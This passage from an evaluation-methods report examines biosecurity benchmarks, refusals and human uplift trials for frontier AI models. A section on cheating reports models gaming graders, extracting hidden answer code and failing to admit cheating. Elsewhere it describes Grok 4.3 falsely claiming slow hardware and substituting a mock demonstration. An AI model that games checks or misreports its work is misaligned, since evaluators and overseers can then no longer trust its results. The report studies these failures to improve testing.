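Programming probably explains part of the split. The team corrected simple errors such as wrong indentation, but some submissions also contained faulty logic and mistakes in the biology. An expert would normally do the fragment task with a dedicated design program or by hand, but ABC-Bench required a Python script. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* states that models outpaced the experts most consistently in coding, and suggests that the screening task may therefore be the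 more relevant comparison.

The experts and the models also took slightly different tests. The experts worked from an earlier prompt with more hints about the biology and the method, and the team later changed the set-up of the robot task. The extra hints should have helped the experts, but the models benefited from prompts that had been refined for months, so the net effect is hard to know.

Results from ABLE suggest that experts do better with familiar tools. Cai and colleagues recruited 11 researchers and let them use their own coding environments where the task called for it. The researchers averaged 0.86 on running the design software, level with the best model, and those who had used such software before averaged 0.94. The researchers scored lower than the leading models on writing a plan, at 0.55 compared with 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4. However, they had only an hour for the plan, and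 the scoring guide rewarded completeness, which favors a model that can write pages in a minute.

How much the coding problem matters depends on who the attacker is. A biologist who cannot program gains a lot from an agent that can, provided the job needs a program. If an ordinary design tool would work just as well, the agent only saves some time, and the scores exaggerate its contribution. ABC-Bench cannot distinguish these cases. It also has no tool-free version of its tasks, so it cannot show how much of a model's score comes from the tools (see "Measuring what tool access adds to a question test").

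### From the simulator to a robot

A script that passes a checking program might still fail on a real machine. To test this, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high, an older model not among the eight, write scripts for a laboratory robot to join harmless pieces of DNA from a commercial test kit. A human assistant photographed the robot's deck for the model, told it where the materials were, and loaded its scripts. All three attempts produced the intended DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing.

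The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues think this is because it did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulator, although it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, the assistant passed every error message back to the model, which typically fixed the problem in one revision. An automatic test without that exchange may therefore underestimate what a model can do with a patient user who knows very little.

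Three successes are encouraging evidence that the simulated task measures something real. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because a process that works only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. The experiment also covered only one routine procedure with known materials. SecureBio describes ABC-Bench as covering a "narrow slice" of the capabilities needed to acquire and deploy a dangerous pathogen.

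### How many runs are enough

An agent may approach a task differently on each attempt, so testers repeat the task. Ten runs is common, but when a task is pass or fail, ten results give only a rough estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

Suppose a model fails all ten runs. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

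(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, so a model that succeeds up to about a quarter of the time could plausibly have failed every run. An attacker who can check the results could also try again. At the upper bound, five independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of at least one success.

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on the true success rate |
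|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 in all ten runs of the robot task, but by the same arithmetic its true rate of perfect scores could be as low as 74%. Liu and colleagues report the result as 1.00 ± 0.00 because they calculate the margin from the variation between runs, which is zero whenever all the runs agree. A zero margin therefore doesn't mean the model is certain to score 1.00 every time.

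Small samples matter even more when testers combine results from several steps. ABLE divides its workflow into eight tasks after the planning stage, and Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's rates of perfect answers on these tasks to estimate its chance of completing the whole workflow. This gives about 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and zero for Claude Sonnet 4, which never produced a perfect answer on one of the tasks. If Claude Sonnet 4's true rate on that task were 26%, its chance of completing the workflow would be about 1.9%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Ten runs are therefore too few to show that only Gemini 3 Pro can complete the workflow.

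Multiplying the rates is a rough method. ABLE gives the agent the correct results of earlier steps where it needs them, so an early mistake cannot spoil a later step as it would in practice. But a real user could repeat a failed step or fix it by hand.

Repeating a task does not make up for having too few tasks, because it shows how reliably a model does that task but little about how it would do on others. ABC-Bench reduces this problem by using up to ten variations of each task, with small changes in wording or detail, but it still covers only three kinds of work. The runs also may not be independent. If the prompt contains a misleading instruction, all ten runs can fail for the same reason, and the true success rate with a better prompt could be far above 26%.

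### Refusals and early stops

A refusal in a question test loses the model one mark, but *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) points out that a refusal at any step of an agentic test can make the whole task fail. If a model has an independent 3% chance of refusing at each step of a 20-step task, it will refuse at least once in about 46% of runs.

Liu and colleagues excluded refused samples from their scores. Counting refusals as zero instead can give a very different score. Suppose a model refuses six runs out of ten and averages 0.90 on the other four. It scores 0.90 if refusals are excluded and 0.36 if they count as zero. Had the model attempted all ten runs, its average could have been anything from 0.36 to 0.96.

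Excluding refusals also raised scores on ABC-Bench's fragment task. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of the samples and scored a perfect 1.00 on the rest. Counting refusals as zero would have lowered its score to about 0.42, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.70 to about 0.35, roughly the experts' mean. Liu and colleagues mark scores with high refusal rates as low-confidence.

Scoring refusals as zero estimates what an ordinary user would get from the model today, while excluding them comes closer to measuring capability. But excluding them can mislead if the runs that end in refusal differ from the rest. For example, a model might refuse only after working out what a task is for, and the excluded runs would then include some of its most perceptive work. Testers should report the refusal rate and both scores.

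A test can't measure a model's ability if the model refuses every task. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every sample of ABC-Bench's screening task, so the benchmark provides no evidence about their ability to do it. In ABLE, seven of the 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every task, so the ranking compares the abilities of only the other eight. This is partly why the older Claude Sonnet 4 shares first place.

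Many refusals come from a provider's filter rather than the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* measured refusals on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary of that work, reports that GPT-5.5's provider blocked 40% of the routine tasks with a filter, while the model refused only 4%. Nearly every set-up refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. LatchBio thinks the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen", which the hazardous tasks were written to avoid.

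Tools can also trigger refusals. *Same Biology, Different Scores* found that models sometimes refused a task when it came with a tool interface but accepted it without one. The cleanest solution is to test a version of the model without safeguards, such as the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI gave METR.

Some runs end early for more ordinary reasons. In ABLE, DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped before it had called any tools or followed its own plan. It averaged 0.29 on running the design software, or 0.97 excluding the runs that stopped early. The higher score seems to rest on only about three runs, but it is probably a better measure of misuse risk, because a user can tell a model that stops halfway to continue. Testers can check this by having the scaffold send that instruction automatically.

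### Cheating

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon* on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model it tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

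METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate. Excluding refusals can likewise remove data on the tasks that matter most.

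Agents in weapons tests, like those in software tests, can usually write code and explore files, which is how a lot of cheating happens. CAISI distinguishes two forms. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information that it would not have in the real situation, such as the teacher's own cress plan in a forgotten folder. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the checking program without doing the work, for example by entering 200 pots in the plan while ordering 20. In CAISI's tests, agents asked to repair software copied a later version that somebody had already fixed. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, though attempts were much more common.

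AISI reported in 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

*CheatBench* (2026) found that explicitly reminding models not to cheat could substantially reduce cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Small changes in wording also mattered. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when the researchers asked for a show of ability against other players instead of a win against the best chess programs. A prompt that demands an almost impossible result may therefore encourage cheating and distort the measurement.

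CAISI recommends that testers state all the rules they intend to enforce, and no others. It also recommends protecting the files used in scoring and adding checks that the agent does not know about. Such checks would suit the cress plan, since the program could compare the number of pots in the plan with the number on the order list.

Somebody still has to read the transcripts, because AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found more ordinary faults, including refusals and broken tools. In ABLE, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest of any model on one of the research tasks, but its transcripts showed that it had hardly used its tools. Cai and colleagues suspect it was reciting the answer from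 its training data.

People can't read thousands of long transcripts without help, so CAISI uses several language models to flag suspicious passages and has people check them. The reviewing models were more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. In a weapons test, sharing the intended solution would give more systems and people access to hazardous answers, so the reviewers would need the same security as the test itself.

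Cheating is harder to define in tests of weapons risk, because an attacker has no reason to follow the rules. A coding test should probably count finding a published answer online as cheating, but someone seeking a weapon could use such an answer. Reading the checking program's hidden files wouldn't help an attacker, because those files exist only in the test. Testers therefore need to decide before the first run which shortcuts would work for an attacker, and count those as successes.

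## Measuring what tool access adds to a question test

To measure how much tools add to a model's score, which ABC-Bench cannot do, a tester has to give the same model the same goal with and without tools and score both results the same way. The tester also has to vary the number of attempts and the computing budget separately, because a model with tools normally gets more of both.

Suppose testers run the cress task in four ways and record how often the model produces a sound plan. The numbers are invented.

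| | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 30% | 40% |
| With tools | 45% | 70% |

Of the 40 percentage points between the 30% and the 70%, repetition alone adds 10 and tools alone add 15. The other 15 appear only when the model has both, presumably because it can use the tools to check one draft before it writes the next. Comparing only the 30% with the 70% would wrongly credit all 40 points to the tools. The effect of the computing budget also needs to be measured separately. If the model with tools works for an hour and the model without them answers in ten seconds, some of the difference may come from the extra thinking. Testing every combination of the three factors, at two levels each, takes eight sets of runs, which is probably why testers rarely do it.

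Whether it is worth measuring what tool access adds depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to release a model that can browse and run code mostly needs the 70% figure, since users will have the tools and can try again. Someone deciding whether to restrict a biological design tool needs to know what that tool adds. A tester who has only a model's question score and wants to guess how it would do with tools also needs to know how much tools add.

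### How DRYLAB-Bench works

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Fudan University attempted a comparison of this kind in *DRYLAB-Bench*, released in October 2026. They gave 15 models 30 scenarios, each in three wordings, so every model had 90 chances to answer. In each scenario, the model proposed small changes to a protein that would make it more hazardous in a specified way, then submitted its best three with its confidence in each.

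Biologists had already measured the effects of nearly 188,000 such changes in other research. The researchers hid those measurements from the models and scored the models' designs against them. This clever method let them test a hazardous skill without making anything dangerous or relying on a language model to judge the answers.

The researchers scored each model's designs at three points: after a single reply without tools, after one round in which the model could consult biological design tools and revise, and after up to four such rounds. The single reply resembles a static question test with open-ended answers. The model submits its answer in the same form each time, which avoids comparing a multiple-choice answer with a finished product.

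The score is easiest to follow with a harmless example. Suppose a laboratory has measured how well thousands of variants of a laundry enzyme remove stains, and the results have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A model submits three variants that measured 70, 55 and 40, which are 2, 0.5 and −1 standard deviations from the mean. It gave them confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Its score is the average of the three, weighted by confidence:

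(0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1)) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8.

A score of zero therefore means the designs were no better than the average variant in the laboratory's collection. Results more than three standard deviations from the mean count as three, so one outlier cannot dominate the score. About 84% of the designs that models submitted after the final round matched an existing measurement. Software estimated the effects of the others, which counted less toward the score.

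Because the score is weighted by confidence, a model can raise it without designing anything new. If the model later submits the same three enzymes with confidences of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, its score rises from 0.8 to about 1.34. This is partly reasonable, since a user would probably try the enzyme with the highest confidence first. But some of any gain from tools may come from more accurate confidence ratings rather than better enzymes.

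### A modest gain

| | One reply, no tools | One round with tools | Up to four rounds with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled score, refusals excluded | 0.359 | 0.407 | 0.475 |
| Pooled score, refusals counted as zero | 0.249 | 0.275 | 0.317 |
| Designs in the most hazardous tenth | 21.4% | Not reported | 23.5% |

*DRYLAB-Bench* describes this as a marked amplification of the threat, which seems too strong. If the measurements followed a bell curve, a design scoring 0.359 would outrank about 64% of the measured variants, and one scoring 0.475 about 68%. The share of designs in the top tenth rose by only 2.1 percentage points. Random choices would land there 10% of the time, so the models were already doing twice as well as chance before they had tools.

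If the tools mainly help models discard bad designs, the average can rise while the share in the top tenth barely changes. In the enzyme example, replacing the worst variant with an average one raises the score from 0.8 to 1.05 but leaves the best variant unchanged. Someone who can test several designs and keep the best would save some effort but end up with the same enzyme, so for that person the share in the top tenth is the more useful figure.

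It is fairly clear that tool access raises scores, since 13 of the 15 models improved and the two that fell, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, lost only 0.012 and 0.001. The size of the average gain is less certain. Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of its 90 requests, so its gain of 0.467 is based on three answers, yet it counts as much in the pooled average as the result of a model that answered everything. Without Claude Fable 5, the average gain falls from 0.116 to 0.091.

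### Were the tools responsible?

The three conditions are stages of one run. The researchers recorded the model's first answer, let it consult the tools, recorded its answer again, and let it continue. Unlike separate runs, this design prevents a model from doing better with tools just because it happened to start with better ideas. However, by the last stage the model has had tools, several attempts and more time to think, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

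The first answer is also a slightly unfair baseline because the prompt had already listed the tools that would become available. A model may write a less thorough first draft when the prompt suggests it can revise later. Nobody knows whether that happened here.

To separate repetition from tools, the researchers ran the models again with the same number of rounds but no tools. The average score was 0.371, which is 0.012 above the single reply. This average change is imprecise because individual models' scores changed by between −1.19 and +0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Across 15 models, that gives a margin of error of about ±0.21. Repetition could therefore account for the whole gain of 0.116, or it could make the designs worse. *DRYLAB-Bench* describes this control as too noisy to rely on.

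Some evidence suggests that the models used the tool results. They cited specific tool results in about three-quarters of their revisions and classified 42% of the results as evidence against their own designs. But a model can cite a result without benefiting from it. In 372 of the 861 runs that reached the middle stage, the model had not requested any tool by then, although it had received a preview of the results.

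One scenario raises further doubt that good tool results explain the whole gain. One tool's readings ran strongly opposite to the laboratory measurements, a second tool was almost uninformative, and a third was unavailable. The 11 models that answered still gained 0.22 on average, nearly twice the pooled gain. Some of them may have understood the biology well enough to interpret the first tool's readings in reverse, or the extra rounds may have helped regardless of the tool results. A single scenario cannot settle the question.

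A better-controlled experiment would shuffle the tool results, so that the model receives realistic readings from a different design. If its score rose as much as it does with the correct readings, their content could not be the reason. The researchers considered this and decided against it, partly because a model might notice the mismatch and discount the readings. They also did not test an ordinary search program with the same tools. If such a program did as well as the language models, the models' main contribution would be convenience, which still matters for a user who cannot program.

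The measured gain from tools may also depend on elicitation. The researchers set reasoning effort to low wherever the provider allowed it, because higher settings took minutes per step. More effort might improve the first answers and shrink the gain, or it might help models use the tools better and enlarge it. The ranking suggests that the test did not bring out every model's full ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.302 with tools, well below the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.531, and the newer model seems unlikely to be that much worse at biology. Astra also refused two-thirds of the requests, so the two models' scores come from different mixtures of tasks.

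Even a perfect experiment of this kind would fall far short of measuring harm. Each measurement covers one property of a protein with one change, under laboratory conditions. It does not show how several changes would interact or how an organism carrying them would behave. *DRYLAB-Bench* makes no claim about living organisms, and its scores are best treated as evidence of skill at one early step in protein design.

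### Do weaker models gain more?

*DRYLAB-Bench* reports that models with lower first scores tended to gain more (a correlation of −0.42). It attributes this to tools pulling all models towards the same ceiling, which leaves weaker models more room to improve. If that is right, a low question score is a poor basis for ruling out a danger, because the models that look safest would be the ones that tools improve most.

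However, noise alone can produce this kind of correlation. The gain is the final score minus the first score, so bad luck in the first score lowers that score and raises the gain by the same amount. If a class of equally able pupils took two equally hard tests, a pupil who scored an unlucky 44 on the first would probably do better on the second, and one who scored a lucky 56 would probably do worse. Even if nobody learned anything between the tests, the correlation between first score and gain across the class would be about −0.71.

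The final scores are hardly closer together than the first ones, although they should be if weaker models were really catching up. Without Claude Fable 5, which has three answers, the standard deviation of the models' scores only falls from 0.104 to 0.096. A common correction compares each model's gain with the average of its first and final scores, so that equal amounts of luck in the two cancel out. With this correction, the correlation in the published figures becomes +0.17 with all 15 models and −0.13 without Claude Fable 5. With so few models, neither is distinguishable from zero.

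The pattern may not be an artefact, because the first and final answers start from the same set of ideas, so some of the luck affects both scores and cancels out when the gain is calculated. But the ceiling explanation also fits some models badly. Kimi K3 had the highest first score, 0.519, and still gained 0.112, about the average.

Even if weaker models don't gain more in general, a rule-out can fail if one weak-looking model improves enough to matter. GPT-5.6 Sol was ninth of the 15 on the first answer and fourth with tools, while DeepSeek V4 Flash went from fourth to eleventh. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gained about 0.2, which moved them from near the bottom to the middle. Some of this movement is surely noise, but a tester cannot assume that a model will keep its rank when it is given tools.

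Testers who run a question test without tools can leave a margin for what tools would add. If a tester considers a score of 0.5 worrying and has seen tools add up to 0.2, only a score below 0.3 without tools is reassuring. The margin has to grow as tools improve, and it is only as reliable as the sample of models used to estimate it. For a model near the limit, running the test with tools would be simpler.

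### Choosing a tool and operating it

RAND tested whether agents could find and use biological design tools. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 61 questions about which tool suits a given job. About half asked this directly, such as which program would be useful for generating protein structures. The others described a biological design goal that carried some risk, and the model had to work out what sort of tool the goal required. All the agents could search the web.

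Many models scored about 80% on the plain questions but only 30% to 70% on the scenarios. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse on the scenarios. A tester who used only the plain questions would have overestimated how well models can choose a tool for a real project. The comparison is not exact, because RAND wrote the two sets separately and the scenarios may have been harder.

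RAND asked every question in two formats, as a choice among 53 tools and as an open question. Models did only slightly better with the list. The difference was far smaller than the 26 to 46 point drop in scores between LAB-Bench and its successor, perhaps because a model can learn little from a list of 53 names that it couldn't find with a web search.

Lee and colleagues then had the agents operate two tools. One task was to navigate a published program's files and reproduce calculations that the researchers had removed. The other was to use a protein-design program correctly, first on a harmless fluorescent protein and then on a viral one. Agents that attempted the tasks could generally complete them, but few did so every time. They often understood the program and chose a sensible approach, then made one mistake, such as overlooking a gap in a data file. Grok 4.3 frequently concluded that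 its computer was too slow for the design program, although it had been told otherwise, and substituted a mock demonstration.

RAND wrote several versions of each task with increasing amounts of biological information, to imitate users with increasing expertise. If a lack of biological knowledge were limiting the agents, the more detailed prompts should have helped. The agents did better with more detail on the fluorescent protein, but worse on the viral protein, and there was no consistent pattern on the calculation task. Lee and colleagues suspect that the extra detail drew attention to an incomplete source of data. Refusals by the strongest models make the comparison less clear, but it suggests that operating a tool depends on more than the biology a question test measures.

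RAND's agents had to work alone from a single prompt. Some of the failed attempts would have succeeded if a user had noticed the gap in the data file or told Grok to carry on, so the success rates probably understate what a person and an agent could do together. But RAND had already installed the software, and it checked only that the agent used the design program properly, not whether the resulting proteins would work. The study also had no human baseline, so it cannot show how much easier an agent makes these tools to use.

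### Two assessments with both kinds of test

SecureBio ran both question tests and agentic evaluations on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before its release, and later did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, though the models could still refuse on their own.

| Test | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0%, a record | About 54%, a record |
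| MBCT | 56.2% | About 60%, a record |
| HPCT | 64.7% | No record |
| WCB | 53.2% | About 68%, a record |
| ABC-Bench | Above the median expert, no record | A version without refusals set a record on the screening task |
| ABLE | Level with leading models when it answered | Best on every task it attempted |
| ReproBAIT (rebuilding a published biological AI tool from its paper) | Not reported | Recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average |

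Both kinds of test put the models above typical experts and suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger than GPT-5.5. Either kind would also have supported OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models in the same family, Terra and Luna, as "High" in biological and chemical risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release.

GPT-5.5 set a record on VCT but on none of the ABC-Bench tasks. SecureBio's reviewers found that it reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting a script with faulty indentation. VCT would not expose such an error. Still, the lack of records on ABC-Bench is weak evidence of a gap, because other models had already achieved the maximum score of 1.00 on two of the three tasks, at least on the samples they did not refuse.

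Refusals differed much more. GPT-5.5 refused fewer than 5% of the questions on each of the four question tests. On the agentic evaluations, it wholly or partly refused 23% of the screening samples, and every run of ABLE's planning task contained a refusal. In some of those refusals, the model declined, proposed an alternative, and then supplied much of what the task required. A tester who looked only for the wording of a refusal would have overestimated the model's caution.

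SecureBio called GPT-5.6 Sol's record on the screening task its most striking result, but judged the model's solution inconvenient for an attacker to use. The question tests barely reflected this improvement, since the model's VCT score was only about two points higher than GPT-5.5's. However, the version that set the record had been trained not to refuse. The ordinary version declined the task outright, as did other leading models with safeguards. Part of the apparent jump may therefore come from finally testing a strong model that did not refuse.

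Question scores can also change for reasons unrelated to a new model. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio puts that model about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5 on WCB, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored 53.2%. This gap of about six points is roughly two-thirds as large as the gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it could come from a later version of GPT-5.5 or a different way of running the test. Running GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, seems to have made little difference on WCB, since SecureBio reports about 68% both with and without it.

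### The case for agentic tests

The argument that agentic tests reveal something that question tests miss has four premises.

1. Using an AI model to get past a technical obstacle often takes a series of actions, and each action depends on the result of the one before.
2. A static question test scores a single reply, so it cannot observe the model carrying out such a series.
3. A model's question score does not reliably predict how well it carries out the series.
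4. The obstacles that agentic tests cover are ones that would hold up an attacker.

RAND's agents illustrate the first premise because they had to read a program's instructions, find data, run code and respond to errors, and one mistake could ruin the result.

The second premise is true almost by definition. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk that presents both VCT and ABC-Bench, describes VCT's restriction to single-turn conversations as a limitation and a reason to test agents on tasks.

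Most of the empirical disagreement is about the third premise. The evidence suggests that question scores do not closely predict agentic scores. If they did, testers could avoid the expense of building an environment and reading the transcripts. The models RAND tested could name a suitable tool more reliably than they could operate one, and several models changed rank in DRYLAB-Bench once they had tools. A model's first answers also seem to depend partly on recall. In the 16 DRYLAB-Bench scenarios where the models converged on certain designs, those common designs scored 0.67 on average, against 0.38 for designs that only one or two models proposed. With tools, answers built mainly on common designs did no better than the others (0.57 against 0.60).

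None of this is a direct test of the premise. RAND's two exercises differ in too many ways to compare their scores, and noise probably explains part of the reshuffling in DRYLAB-Bench. A direct study would give both kinds of test to a few dozen models without refusals and measure how well one set of scores predicts the other. SecureBio is well placed to run it, because its public dashboard already shows question and agentic scores for models from nine companies over more than three years. The existing data would probably not be enough, since refusals would leave many gaps in the agentic scores.

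The fourth premise is the weakest. Agentic tests favour steps that people do on a computer, but an attacker may be held up by something else, such as keeping a culture alive or working out why an experiment gave no result. VCT covers such problems more than any of these agentic evaluations does. On this point, a question test may be closer to the real obstacle, even though the model only has to choose from a list.

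Agentic scores are also harder to trust than scores from question tests. METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating. Question tests are simpler, and a disputed answer is easy to look up.

How much these objections matter depends on the route in the threat model. If an attacker has to design a new protein, operating design software is central, and a question test that leaves it out has a serious gap. If the attacker is a beginner following a known method that needs no such software, a model's skill with it adds little, and good questions about laboratory problems are more relevant. RAND worries that a beginner may also take a route that used to require a specialist in the software. A testing programme that covers both routes needs both kinds of test. If it has room for only a few agentic tasks, they should cover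 software steps that would stop the attacker it has in mind.

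## Checking test scores against people and laboratory work

Question tests and agentic evaluations both score a model working alone. In most threat models, a person uses the model, and that person may ask the wrong question, disbelieve a correct answer or ruin the sample. They might also have managed part of the work without AI. Test scores don't account for these possibilities, so measuring uplift requires recruiting people and observing them as they attempt the work.

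### How an uplift trial works

In this design, which comes from medicine, researchers assign volunteers at random to two groups, let only one group use the models, set both the same task and compare the results. If the volunteers chose their own group, the keenest computer users would probably choose the one with the models, and researchers could not separate the effect of their skill from the effect of the models.

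The control group can still use the internet. Transformer recounts an early sceptical view that language models could tell an attacker nothing that a search engine couldn't, and comparison with this group tests that view directly. Such a group is getting harder to maintain because search engines now show AI-written answers above their links, and researchers have to block those answers.

Researchers also decide in advance which outcome will count. Suppose a trial of a useless product measures 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a researcher who chose the outcome afterwards could report the false alarm as the result. To avoid a similar bias, the people who mark the work should not know which group produced it.

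The first uplift studies assessed only written plans. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. Answers from those with GPT-4 were more accurate on average, by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. That year RAND had people write attack plans with and without models and also found no significant difference. Both results are out of date because the models were far weaker than today's.

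### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, the non-profit that helped build ABC-Bench, ran a much larger hands-on trial from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-six could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

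The laboratory was fully equipped, but the participants received little beyond safety training. They had to find their own methods and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers who took no part in the scoring collected the samples, which were identified by code names, and mixed the two groups' samples together.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Completing all three was the main outcome, fixed in advance. The rates for single tasks below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

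| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

Multiplying success rates to estimate the chance of finishing a whole workflow, as Cai and colleagues suggested for ABLE, can make a route look harder than it is. Here, multiplying the three core rates predicts that about 2% of the model group and 1.2% of the internet group would finish, but the real figures were several times higher. This is partly because participants could attempt the virus only after succeeding with the cells, and probably also because people who were good at one task were good at the others.

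### What nine completions can show

With only nine completions, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the main result. The model group completed the sequence 0.79 times as often as the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would finish with models and 12% without, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial contradicts a gain that large. By a standard calculation, the observed counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. But the forecast also implied that models would multiply the completion rate by 2.25, and the trial cannot exclude that. If models doubled a very small chance of success, each beginner's chance would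 still be small, but the expected number of successes among all the beginners who try would double.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

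The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that someone with AI succeeds about 1.4 times as often as someone without it on a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence), and the model gives an 85.5% probability that the AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. It is still probably the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests that a modest benefit is likely but unproven.

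The model group also did better on other measures. A larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached each of 21 stages, out of 22 that the researchers tracked. This is less impressive than it sounds, since anyone who reaches a late stage also counts at every earlier one. The model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group grew cells successfully, but leaving out people who attended less often can upset the balance that random assignment created.

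### Novices at a computer

Models helped beginners far more when all the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answer questions from VCT and five other tests, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience attempted agentic tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

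Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). On VCT, beginners' scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the virologists' 22%. On ABC-Bench's fragment task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78.

The models often scored higher on their own than beginners did using them. On MBCT, models alone scored 49.2% and beginners using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Someone who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one will sometimes reject the right one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

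One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard questions, on which beginners with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from the test posted in full online, so the result is weak evidence that a person with a model does better than the model alone.

On a long virology task, beginners without models scored 58% and those with models scored 53%. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the models' usual advantage. If they are right, much of the uplift on such a task comes from finding the right document, and it would be much smaller when measured against a control group with a good reading list.

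The question-test results come from only ten people, however many questions each answered. Some participants also had experience in evaluating language models or writing prompts, so an ordinary beginner might have got less out of the models.

### Why the results differ

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so model age cannot explain why one found large uplift and the other found little. The models' age also limits how far either study's findings apply to the models of late 2026.

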